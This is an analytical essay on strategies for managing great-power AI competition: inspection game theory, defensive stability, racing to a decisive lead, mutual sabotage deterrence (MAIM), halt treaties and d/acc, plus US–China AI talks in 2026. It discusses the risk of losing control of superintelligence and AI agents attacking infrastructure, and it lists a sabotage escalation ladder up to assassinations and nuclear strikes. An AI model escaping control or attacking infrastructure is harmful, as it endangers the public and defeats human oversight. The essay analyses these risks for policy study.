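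Inspections can remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose they catch cheating in time with probability *q*, and the two sides then return to a race at even odds, which is worth 0 on average. Cheating on a cooperative rival is then worth 100 × (1 − *q*), which is less than the 95 from cooperating if *q* exceeds 5 per cent.

Fear of being cheated is harder to overcome. If inspections catch a cheat half the time (*q* = 0.5), a state that keeps the agreement gets 95 against an honest rival but averages −50 against a cheat. A state that cheats averages 50 against an honest rival and 0 against another cheat. Keeping the agreement is therefore better only if the rival's chance of cheating is below about 47 per cent. In general, if the rival cheats with probability *p*, keeping the agreement is better only if *q* exceeds 0.05 + 0.95*p*, so the chance of catching a cheat must be slightly higher than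 the chance that the rival is one. Good inspections raise *q* and also give the rival less reason to cheat.

These results assume that each government has an even chance of winning a race. A government that expects to win has less to lose if the agreement collapses, as the next table shows with *q* held at one half.

| Government's estimate of its chance of winning a race | Value of the race to that government | Keeping the agreement is better while the rival's chance of cheating is below |
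|---|---|---|
| 25% | −50 | 74% |
| 50% | 0 | 47% |
| 75% | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 80 | 5% |

If two governments each put their own chance of winning the race at 75 per cent, both must be at least 79 per cent sure of the other's honesty. At least one of them is wrong about its chances, but they may not find out until after the race has begun.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more hopeful result for a related choice, whether to race to build superintelligence. They think the winner of such a race might lose control of the system, provoke a war or destroy its own democracy. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the Stag Hunt. With these payoffs, a state should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 89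 per cent likely to race.

Most of the difference comes from what the winner gets. Katzke and Futerman give a state that races alone a fifth of what it would get from cooperation, while Drexler gives it slightly more than cooperation would. Drexler expects people to be able to steer very powerful AI, so he has less reason to think that winning would be a disaster. His optimism about control therefore makes cooperation between states harder to achieve.

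States that fear superintelligence may still race to build it. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If that government considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, it will build its own.

### Whether abundance makes a larger share worth less

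Drexler scores dominance only five points above mutual defence because he expects AI to make both sides so rich that a larger share hardly matters. A footnote in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* expresses this as logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction.

Suppose two states each hold half of today's wealth and value wealth logarithmically. If total wealth grows a thousandfold and the shares stay the same, each state's utility rises by ln(1,000), or about 6.9. A state that also raises its share from 50 to 90 per cent gains a further ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.59, which is only about a twelfth as much. If a failed attempt to get the larger share would leave the state with just today's wealth, it should accept no more than about an 8 per cent risk of failure.

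But on a logarithmic scale, the larger share is worth 0.59 whether or not the economy grows. Growth adds something much bigger that a conflict might destroy. If the growth would happen even after a conflict, and the loser would end up with 10 per cent of the larger total, the state should accept a risk of losing of up to 27 per cent, the same as it would without growth.

Drexler's argument therefore holds if a bid for dominance endangers the growth. A nuclear war almost certainly would endanger it. But a leader who expected to win quickly through cyberattacks might see little danger, and abundance would then do little to restrain that leader.

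Drexler also specifies that the growth must come in one large move rather than a series of small steps. At 7 per cent a year, one year's growth adds about 0.07, less than an eighth of the value of the larger share. A government thinking only about the next year would see more to gain from a bigger share than from growth, even if growth would matter far more over a century.

### Pressing a rival to cooperate

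One power may see the value of mutual defence before the other does. Drexler suggests that it could then pressure its rival into an arrangement that benefits both sides, an approach he calls coercive cooperation. The pressure would have to overcome ignorance of the option, military institutions organised around winning, and the fear that the other side will exploit any restraint.

Drexler borrows Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings. In a threat, a state says it will impose a punishment that would also hurt itself, such as a nuclear strike in response to an attack on an ally. A warning is a statement about what would follow naturally, such as a country defending its own territory. Drexler prefers warnings about the dangers of the race, backed by open analysis that the rival can check. He would also welcome similar pressure from the rival.

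Drexler's plan becomes riskier if a rival refuses to join, because even a peaceful government might do so. He writes that a rival which understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it signals potential hostile intent, so the first power would naturally build up its forces. By his own scores, however, a peaceful government should stay out if it thinks inspections would catch only 30 per cent of cheating and sees a 40 per cent chance that the other side would cheat. Treating its refusal as hostile would restart the security dilemma.

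Pressure can also convince a state that it must act soon. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil exports to Japan while building a much larger navy. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength late that year to about 30 per cent by 1944, and Japan attacked in December. The United States was demanding that Japan withdraw from China, so this was ordinary coercion and not a test of Drexler's version. But a rival under pressure has to guess which kind it faces. The state applying the pressure could make that easier by stating exactly what would end the pressure and accepting the same limits on its own forces.

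### Shifting power and promises

Japan's decision illustrates a more general problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so costly that some peaceful settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state that is growing stronger can't commit to not using its future strength. Robert Powell developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining fail even when both sides know all the facts.

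Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100 in each of two rounds. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning now but only 10 per cent in the second round. If A attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10, or 130. If A waits, the most B would give it is the whole prize in the first round and 20 in the second, because B could expect 80 from a war in the second round. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to A, so A attacks.

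Both would have preferred a deal that gave A 100 in the first round and 40 in the second, but A has no reason to believe B's promise of the 40. If A's chance fell only to 30 per cent, B would be willing to leave A 40 without any promise, and peace could hold. Sudden changes in power are therefore more dangerous than gradual ones, and AI could make changes in power much more sudden.

Defensive stability could solve this problem. If the two states divide the prize 70 to 30 in the first round, and both then build defences that the other can't break through, A gets 140 over the two rounds, more than it could expect from war, and B gets 60 instead of 50. A no longer has to trust B, because B's later strength doesn't help B take A's share. The end of the Cold War provides some evidence for this. The Soviet Union lost power quickly in the late 1980s without starting a preventive war, and its nuclear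 weapons must have made decline less frightening by making invasion unlikely.

The solution is less attractive to a rising state, which would have to accept a smaller share than it could demand later. It may stall if it thinks its rival won't attack. China's position on nuclear weapons may partly reflect this. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. An agreement that allowed each country its present arsenal would keep China in third place, so China has less reason to accept limits.

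### The advantage of finishing first

Building the defences could itself cause a sudden shift in power. Suppose states A and B each have attacking forces of 30 units. Each month, A adds enough defences to withstand 5 more units of attack, while B adds enough to withstand 3 more.

| Month | Attack A can withstand | Attack B can withstand | Who is safe if neither cuts its forces | Largest attacking force A can keep without endangering B |
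|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6 | Neither | 6 |
| 6 | 30 | 18 | Only A | 18 |
| 10 | 50 | 30 | Both | 30 |

Between the sixth month and the tenth, A can attack B without fearing an attack in return. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to strike before the sixth month. A can remove that reason by cutting its attacking forces to 18 by the sixth month. It can do this because it no longer needs them to deter B from invading.

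A could also slow its own building or help B build faster. Cutting its attacking forces would probably be more convincing, because inspectors can watch A destroy its launchers, whereas B might suspect a hidden flaw in any defences that A supplied. Gorbachev had similar doubts when Reagan offered to share his missile shield. Cuts work less well for forces that nobody can count, such as cyber weapons.

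Both states could also divide the transition into small steps. In Drexler's table, seeking dominance over a cooperative rival gains only 5 points. If the transition were split into twenty steps with equal stakes, cheating at any one of them would gain a quarter of a point and put all the later benefits at risk. Drexler favours this incremental approach, though he expects AI to make the steps faster. No single step can be large enough to give a cheat a decisive advantage, and there should be no final step after which a state has nothing more to gain from honesty. Inspections and joint maintenance would therefore have to continue indefinitely.

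### States that want to change borders

Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival. A government that wants territory held by another state may see defensive stability as a loss, because strong defences tend to keep borders where they are.

Taiwan is the most dangerous territorial dispute. Commersant reports that in May 2026 Xi Jinping warned Donald Trump that mishandling the issue could lead to conflict between their countries. The White House's summary of the meeting didn't mention Taiwan. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three powers' declaration from Shenzhen in November didn't mention the war in Ukraine. Freezing the front there would reward Russia for its invasion, so the victim of an attack can also have good reasons to want borders changed.

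Drexler concedes in a footnote that his scores, which reflect material welfare, may undervalue "reclaiming sacred national soil". If this goal raised the value of dominance to one government from 100 to 200, a race at even odds would be worth 50 to it. Cheating on a cooperative rival would be worthwhile unless the chance of detection exceeded 70 per cent, compared with 5 per cent at the original score. Mutual defence would still be better for that government than a race, but an agreement would require much stronger inspections.

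Governments could protect their homelands first and leave disputed territory to separate talks. This would make an agreement easier but leave Taiwan exposed, and China might have less to fear from retaliation. Governments could also combine defence with political assurances. Taiwan might refrain from declaring independence, which would let Beijing keep hoping for peaceful unification, while China refrained from preparing an invasion. Neither promise would be easy to enforce for long.

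The more useful reply may be that defences can reduce what such a government gives up by agreeing. If Taiwan had enough mines and anti-ship missiles to make an invasion very likely to fail, China would lose little by accepting a ban on invasion fleets. Taiwan can buy these weapons without China's consent. For disputed territory, then, strong defences may have to come before the agreement. A government that sees its chance disappearing may be tempted to attack before those defences are finished.

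### States that want to be first

Some leaders want to be ahead of their rivals even when everyone is rich and safe. If a government cared only about rank, it would score equality at 0, dominance at 100 and subordination at −100. It would then gain by cheating on a cooperative rival unless detection were certain. A government that gave equal weight to rank and Drexler's original scores would value mutual defence at 47.5, and inspections would need to catch more than 52.5 per cent of cheating to deter it.

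This second government seems more realistic. Leaders want prestige, but most also want prosperity and don't want to risk a nuclear war. Drexler writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that China values stability and economic gains, but he gives no evidence there of how it would weigh them against rank.

States also value rank partly because it brings security. As long as a lead in AI might become a military advantage, even a cautious government will want to be ahead. Reliable defences would weaken this motive, and states could still compete for prestige in science, trade and space. Drexler jokes that under mutual defence all parties could enjoy thwarting their adversary's supposed plans for world domination, but an agreement is in fact easier to accept if each leader can present it at home as a victory.

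### US–China talks up to December 2026

The two governments talked more about AI in 2026 than in any earlier year, though not about defensive stability. The table lists the main steps.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi agree that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI |
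| 20 September | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng meet in New York; the two sides propose a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security |
| Late September | Trump and Xi agree in Washington on a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agree that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI |
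| 20 November | Trump announces that he and Xi will establish "joint guardrails" on AI |

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and competition as obstacles to the September plan. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the channel. A stolen model, a hacking attack and a market crash could all count as incidents. Clear answers would matter most if AI agents from one country broke into infrastructure in the other.

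The November understanding on military decisions is closer to arms control but very loose. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. The Chinese foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations would count as major.

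Bessent's wording is at least compatible with automated defences. He said no major military operation should be launched without a human involved, and an interceptor that reacts to an incoming missile within seconds doesn't launch an operation in the ordinary sense. If the two governments write the rule down, they could require a human decision for attacks while allowing machines to intercept missiles and drones. Such a rule would be hard to verify, but it would be a first attempt to treat attack and defence differently.

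Trump's mention of "joint guardrails" was a change from his usual position that regulation would help China win the AI race. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Competition continued throughout. A new American rule on overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. On 1 December the Commerce Department said some operators already providing these services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. According to VOA, a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot told Reuters that losing all overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from about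 six months to more than a year. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

These controls apply pressure, but nothing suggests that they are coercive cooperation. The United States hasn't offered to lift them in return for mutual limits. Bessent said that the agreement on human control had nothing to do with the competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

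The choice of negotiators also suggests modest aims. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, the two countries' trade teams now coordinate most AI issues. The analysis forecasts that the dialogue will concentrate on issues such as export controls and model governance. Trade officials meet often, which helps the talks continue. But they don't decide how many missiles or interceptors their countries build, so a discussion of defensive stability would have to include the armed forces.

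Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but that Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes him more willing to allow talks. Drexler, by contrast, expects governments to move towards cooperation when they doubt they can win. Both could be right, since a confident leader may agree to a hotline, which wouldn't reduce his country's lead, and still refuse limits that would.

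The talks resemble the low-risk steps that Drexler recommends for the period before a pivot. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could give officials experience of sharing technical information with a rival, which they would need to design inspections. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could make progress there by defining an AI incident and naming the officials to call when one occurs, even if they settle nothing about the race.

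## Alternatives to a negotiated turn to defence

American and Chinese officials could discuss AI incidents for years without discussing limits on attacking forces. Many people who expect very powerful AI soon have other plans for keeping the peace. Some want one side to win the AI race and then offer terms. Others want rivals to threaten each other's AI projects with sabotage, governments to halt development by treaty, or inventors to build protective technology without waiting for anyone's agreement.

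### Winning the race and then offering terms

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the United States and its democratic allies should gain a decisive strategic advantage before China does. He expects a small lead to grow quickly once AI systems can do AI research themselves. If research then runs ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the earlier pace.

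The leader would also apply this speed to weapons. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. A coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. But Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's technology was so effective because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. A more skilful army might therefore have lost less badly to the same weapons.

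Once it becomes clear that the United States will win, Aschenbrenner wants it to offer China a deal rather than conquer it. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. A long lead would also leave time for caution. A state two years ahead could spend six months checking that it controls its AI, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow.

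He thinks an earlier treaty would fail because a few months of secret work might win everything. Cold War arms cuts were stable, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A limit on AI agreed while the technology is changing fast would have no such margin. This is a good argument against relying on limits alone and for strong defences, which would provide a margin by raising the amount a cheater must build to become dangerous.

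The plan assumes that the leader can protect its secrets, control its AI and turn a lead in research into weapons before anyone stops it. Amadori and colleagues note that its supporters don't confidently predict that the democracies will win. It is also unclear whether the winning state could keep its own politics stable. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of the effort, partly because he doesn't want company bosses to control such a weapon, but this leaves open who would restrain the government.

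The danger is greatest just before victory, when Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". He argues that a rival with no chance of winning will accept the deal. But this would work only if the rival had already lost the ability to do serious damage when it realised it could not win, and nuclear weapons could preserve that ability for a long time. The deal also has the commitment problem that Fearon described, since nobody could make the winner keep its promises. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers a partial remedy in which the United States builds its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a tight constraint.

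Aschenbrenner's precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. That history supports his plan less than he suggests. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered under the Baruch Plan to give up its weapons once an international authority controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and tested its own bomb in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, after the two superpowers had worked out its main terms together. The treaty is therefore evidence that rivals can agree to restrain other countries, but not that a leader can impose terms on its main rival. The Baruch Plan's failure doesn't settle whether a decisive lead would make that possible, because the American arsenal of 1946 was too small to provide one.

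This strategy would leave one state able to defeat all the others, so it competes directly with defensive stability. The two may look alike at first, because states in Drexler's late pivot also compete until they turn to defence. A government that intended to pivot could show this by accepting inspections while its rival was still strong enough to resist it.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

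In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state that sought dominance through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage its project. They called the resulting standoff, in which each state would hold back because it expected sabotage, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that such threats would work because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground. Its chips also come through fragile supply chains, and most laboratories protect their secrets poorly. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design their own successors.

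A rival could start with mild interference and increase the pressure if the project continued. Delaney lists the possible steps in order of severity:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres.
2. Sabotage that is hard to trace, such as paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Missile strikes on data centres and the power grid.
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure.
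6. Nuclear explosions at high altitude, to destroy electronics across a whole country.

The early steps are meant to show how seriously the rival takes the project and to leave time for negotiation. Supporters also want governments to build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people and look less like the start of a general war.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that rivals would know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a state could keep each step too small to justify an attack, conceal its work, or spread it over many sites. Even a successful strike might not achieve much, because the owner could rebuild the data centre or move the training elsewhere. The strike might also start a war. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently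 damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that each government must believe its rivals take superintelligence seriously and would attack. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

Another criticism, which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Iskander Rehman and colleagues, is that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having a rival destroy it. Suppose finishing the project is worth 100 to the state, and losing it is worth 0 whether the state stops or a rival sabotages it. Even with a 90 per cent chance of sabotage, continuing is worth 10 on average, while stopping is worth 0. The threat of sabotage deters the state only if an attack would do it more than about 11 in additional harm.

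Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it fails to deter, because it slows the project, forces the owner to spend money on protection, and shows whether the owner is willing to negotiate. They also think vague red lines can work, since no rival has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring nuclear retaliation. They expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice it.

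These replies have some force, but the first changes the strategy. If the threat doesn't deter, rivals have to carry it out, perhaps repeatedly. If each attack had an independent 5 per cent chance of starting a major war, ten attacks would have about a 40 per cent chance of starting one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rightly argues that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation. It also predicts that any such deterrence would be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would eventually make dangerous projects easier to build.

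Delaney divides the prediction into three conditions, using China as the state that is behind. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three conditions hold is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but even someone who thought each condition 80 per cent likely would get only about 51 per cent.

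Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to gain some years until rivals can verify agreements, so it could be used until defensive stability is reached. But MAIM works only while data centres remain easy to attack, which conflicts with the goal of strengthening defences. Delaney suggests that MAIM's supporters might avoid the highest level of cybersecurity for that reason. Drexler expects provably secure software to be AI's first contribution to defence. If a leading state secured its data centres before accepting inspections, its rivals would lose their means of stopping it and get nothing in return. A safe transition would therefore require inspections before stronger protection for data centres.

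### Halting or slowing AI by treaty

Supporters of a halt think that nobody should build superintelligence yet, whoever gets there first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a treaty for this purpose. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks developers are not on course to learn how to control such systems in time. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these rules:

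- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Researchers may not work on methods that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars remain legal.
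- Members can put diplomatic pressure on a violator, impose sanctions, and finally disrupt its project by other means.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models.

The ban on research is the most unusual part of the treaty. It is there because better algorithms could let a cluster small enough to escape monitoring train a model that the treaty was meant to prevent. If an H100 manages about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would need four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations but only about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, 10<sup>22</sup> operations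 would achieve what 10<sup>24</sup> achieve now, so the 16 chips could train such a model in about two weeks.

A halt also needs nearly every country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. They want the full halt to last until researchers have spent years solving problems of AI control, which could take decades.

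Aschenbrenner's objection about secret work applies strongly here, because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues admit that destroying the chips and their factories could extend the time a breakout would need to a decade or more. They chose a milder treaty to keep the benefits of present AI, and they rely on inspectors to notice violations and governments to stop them. They also accept that governments could misuse the monitoring, but they reply that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have much more power to abuse.

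Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and building up to a halt because, they wrote, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to one. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

The calls from inside the industry in September 2026 asked for different things. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news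 agency ANI. These measures are much milder than the draft treaty. Evaluators could tell the public that a company was moving too fast, but could not by themselves make a competitor slow down.

A slowdown could give governments time to prepare for defensive stability, and the institutions that inspected chips might later inspect weapons. A halt of several decades fits Drexler's plan less well, because the plan needs AI good enough to design and mass-produce defences, and the treaty might prevent anyone from building such AI. States could still use existing models to repair software, but probably not to transform their armies.

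The better plan depends largely on whether people can keep very capable AI under control. If they can't, Drexler's red teams, inspection systems and factories would depend on machines that might turn against their owners, and a halt should come first. If they can, a long halt would give up the capacity that mutual defence needs.

### Building defences without an agreement

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom proposed trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development. The order matters even if all of these technologies would eventually be invented, because a vaccine, for example, is much more useful before a pathogen spreads than afterwards.

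Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, developed a version called d/acc. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues that protective tools should not depend on "the good guys" being in charge. He thinks small communities can remain free where defence is easy, but expects either continual danger or a protector who takes and keeps power where attack is easy.

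He imagines an outbreak in 2042 that might once have been five times worse than COVID-19. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and people carry pocket devices that detect the new virus. About 60 per cent of them put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak without government orders.

Some of this work has money behind it:

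- Balvi, Buterin's fund for open-source health projects, received about $100 million in 2022.
- ARIA, a British government research agency, gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million to develop AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.
- DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge.

Together these come to roughly $200 million. They are only examples, but the planned cost of Golden Dome is about 900 times as much.

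The usual objection is that many protective tools also help attackers. Programs that search for software flaws do, and vaccine research may reveal how to make a virus more dangerous. The effect depends on which side's costs fall more. If a tool cuts a defender's costs to a tenth and an attacker's to a fifth, the cost ratio *R* doubles, but if it cuts the attacker's to a twentieth, *R* halves. The same tool could do either, depending on who uses it first, so funders have to consider how people will use a tool as well as what it does.

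The criticism that Buterin found most convincing was that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, too soon to build all these defences. His first answer was legal liability. For example, if an AI hijacked a company's equipment, the company could have to pay for the damage, which would give it a reason to secure the equipment.

If that weren't enough, he would support an emergency brake that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep working. He calls this a stopgap, since what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later. The brake would require governments to cooperate, so in an emergency his strategy would depend on an agreement after all.

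Scher and colleagues think defensive technology would fail even with more time, because at least one new weapon will probably be too hard to defend against. That seems a strong reason not to depend on defences alone, but they are still worth building, since masks, for example, would save lives in an ordinary epidemic.

Of the four alternatives, this one leads most naturally to defensive stability. A state can buy filters and repair its software today without threatening a rival. Missile defence also seems to pass Buterin's test, but a large national shield threatens a rival's ability to retaliate, so governments need an agreement before they build one.

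### Sudden progress, a clear leader and small groups

The strategies depend on different conditions, and each has at least one in which it does badly:

| Strategy | If AI progress is sudden | If one state leads clearly | If capabilities spread to small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win first | The leader may win, but has little time to check that it controls its AI | Most likely to succeed, and most likely to provoke an attack | The winner has to police everyone |
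| Sabotage (MAIM) | Rivals may notice too late | Rivals have the strongest motive to attack | There are too many small targets |
| Halt by treaty | Works only if it is already in force | The leader gives up the most | Limits on large clusters no longer catch everything |
| Defence without agreement | Only defences already built help | Protects citizens, but may not stop the leader | Most useful |
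| Negotiated turn to defence | Too little time for inspections and production | Works only if the leader accepts limits | Needs separate protection against groups |

A sudden jump in AI capability would make every strategy that needs governments to react harder to carry out. If AI went from ordinary to overwhelming in six weeks, a rival that took a month to confirm the change and another month to decide what to do would act too late. Delaney considers such a jump unlikely because progress has been steady. If progress is slow, no one may ever gain a decisive advantage, which would remove the main reasons for racing and for sabotage. MAIM is therefore most relevant when progress happens over months or a few years.

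Although a clear leader gains the least from an agreement, it is also most at risk from rivals acting out of desperation. It could reduce that risk by offering inspections and limits on its own offensive forces while it is still ahead. This would resemble Aschenbrenner's deal, except that rivals would gain their own defences and would not have to rely on the leader's promises.

Every strategy that depends on watching large data centres is less effective against small groups. A government can threaten another government's project, but it can't deter a group it hasn't identified. If a dangerous model can run on a few ordinary computers, neither a treaty nor a missile strike will remove every copy. Secure software, DNA screening, masks and clean air would still help, and governments can begin to provide them whatever strategy they adopt towards one another.
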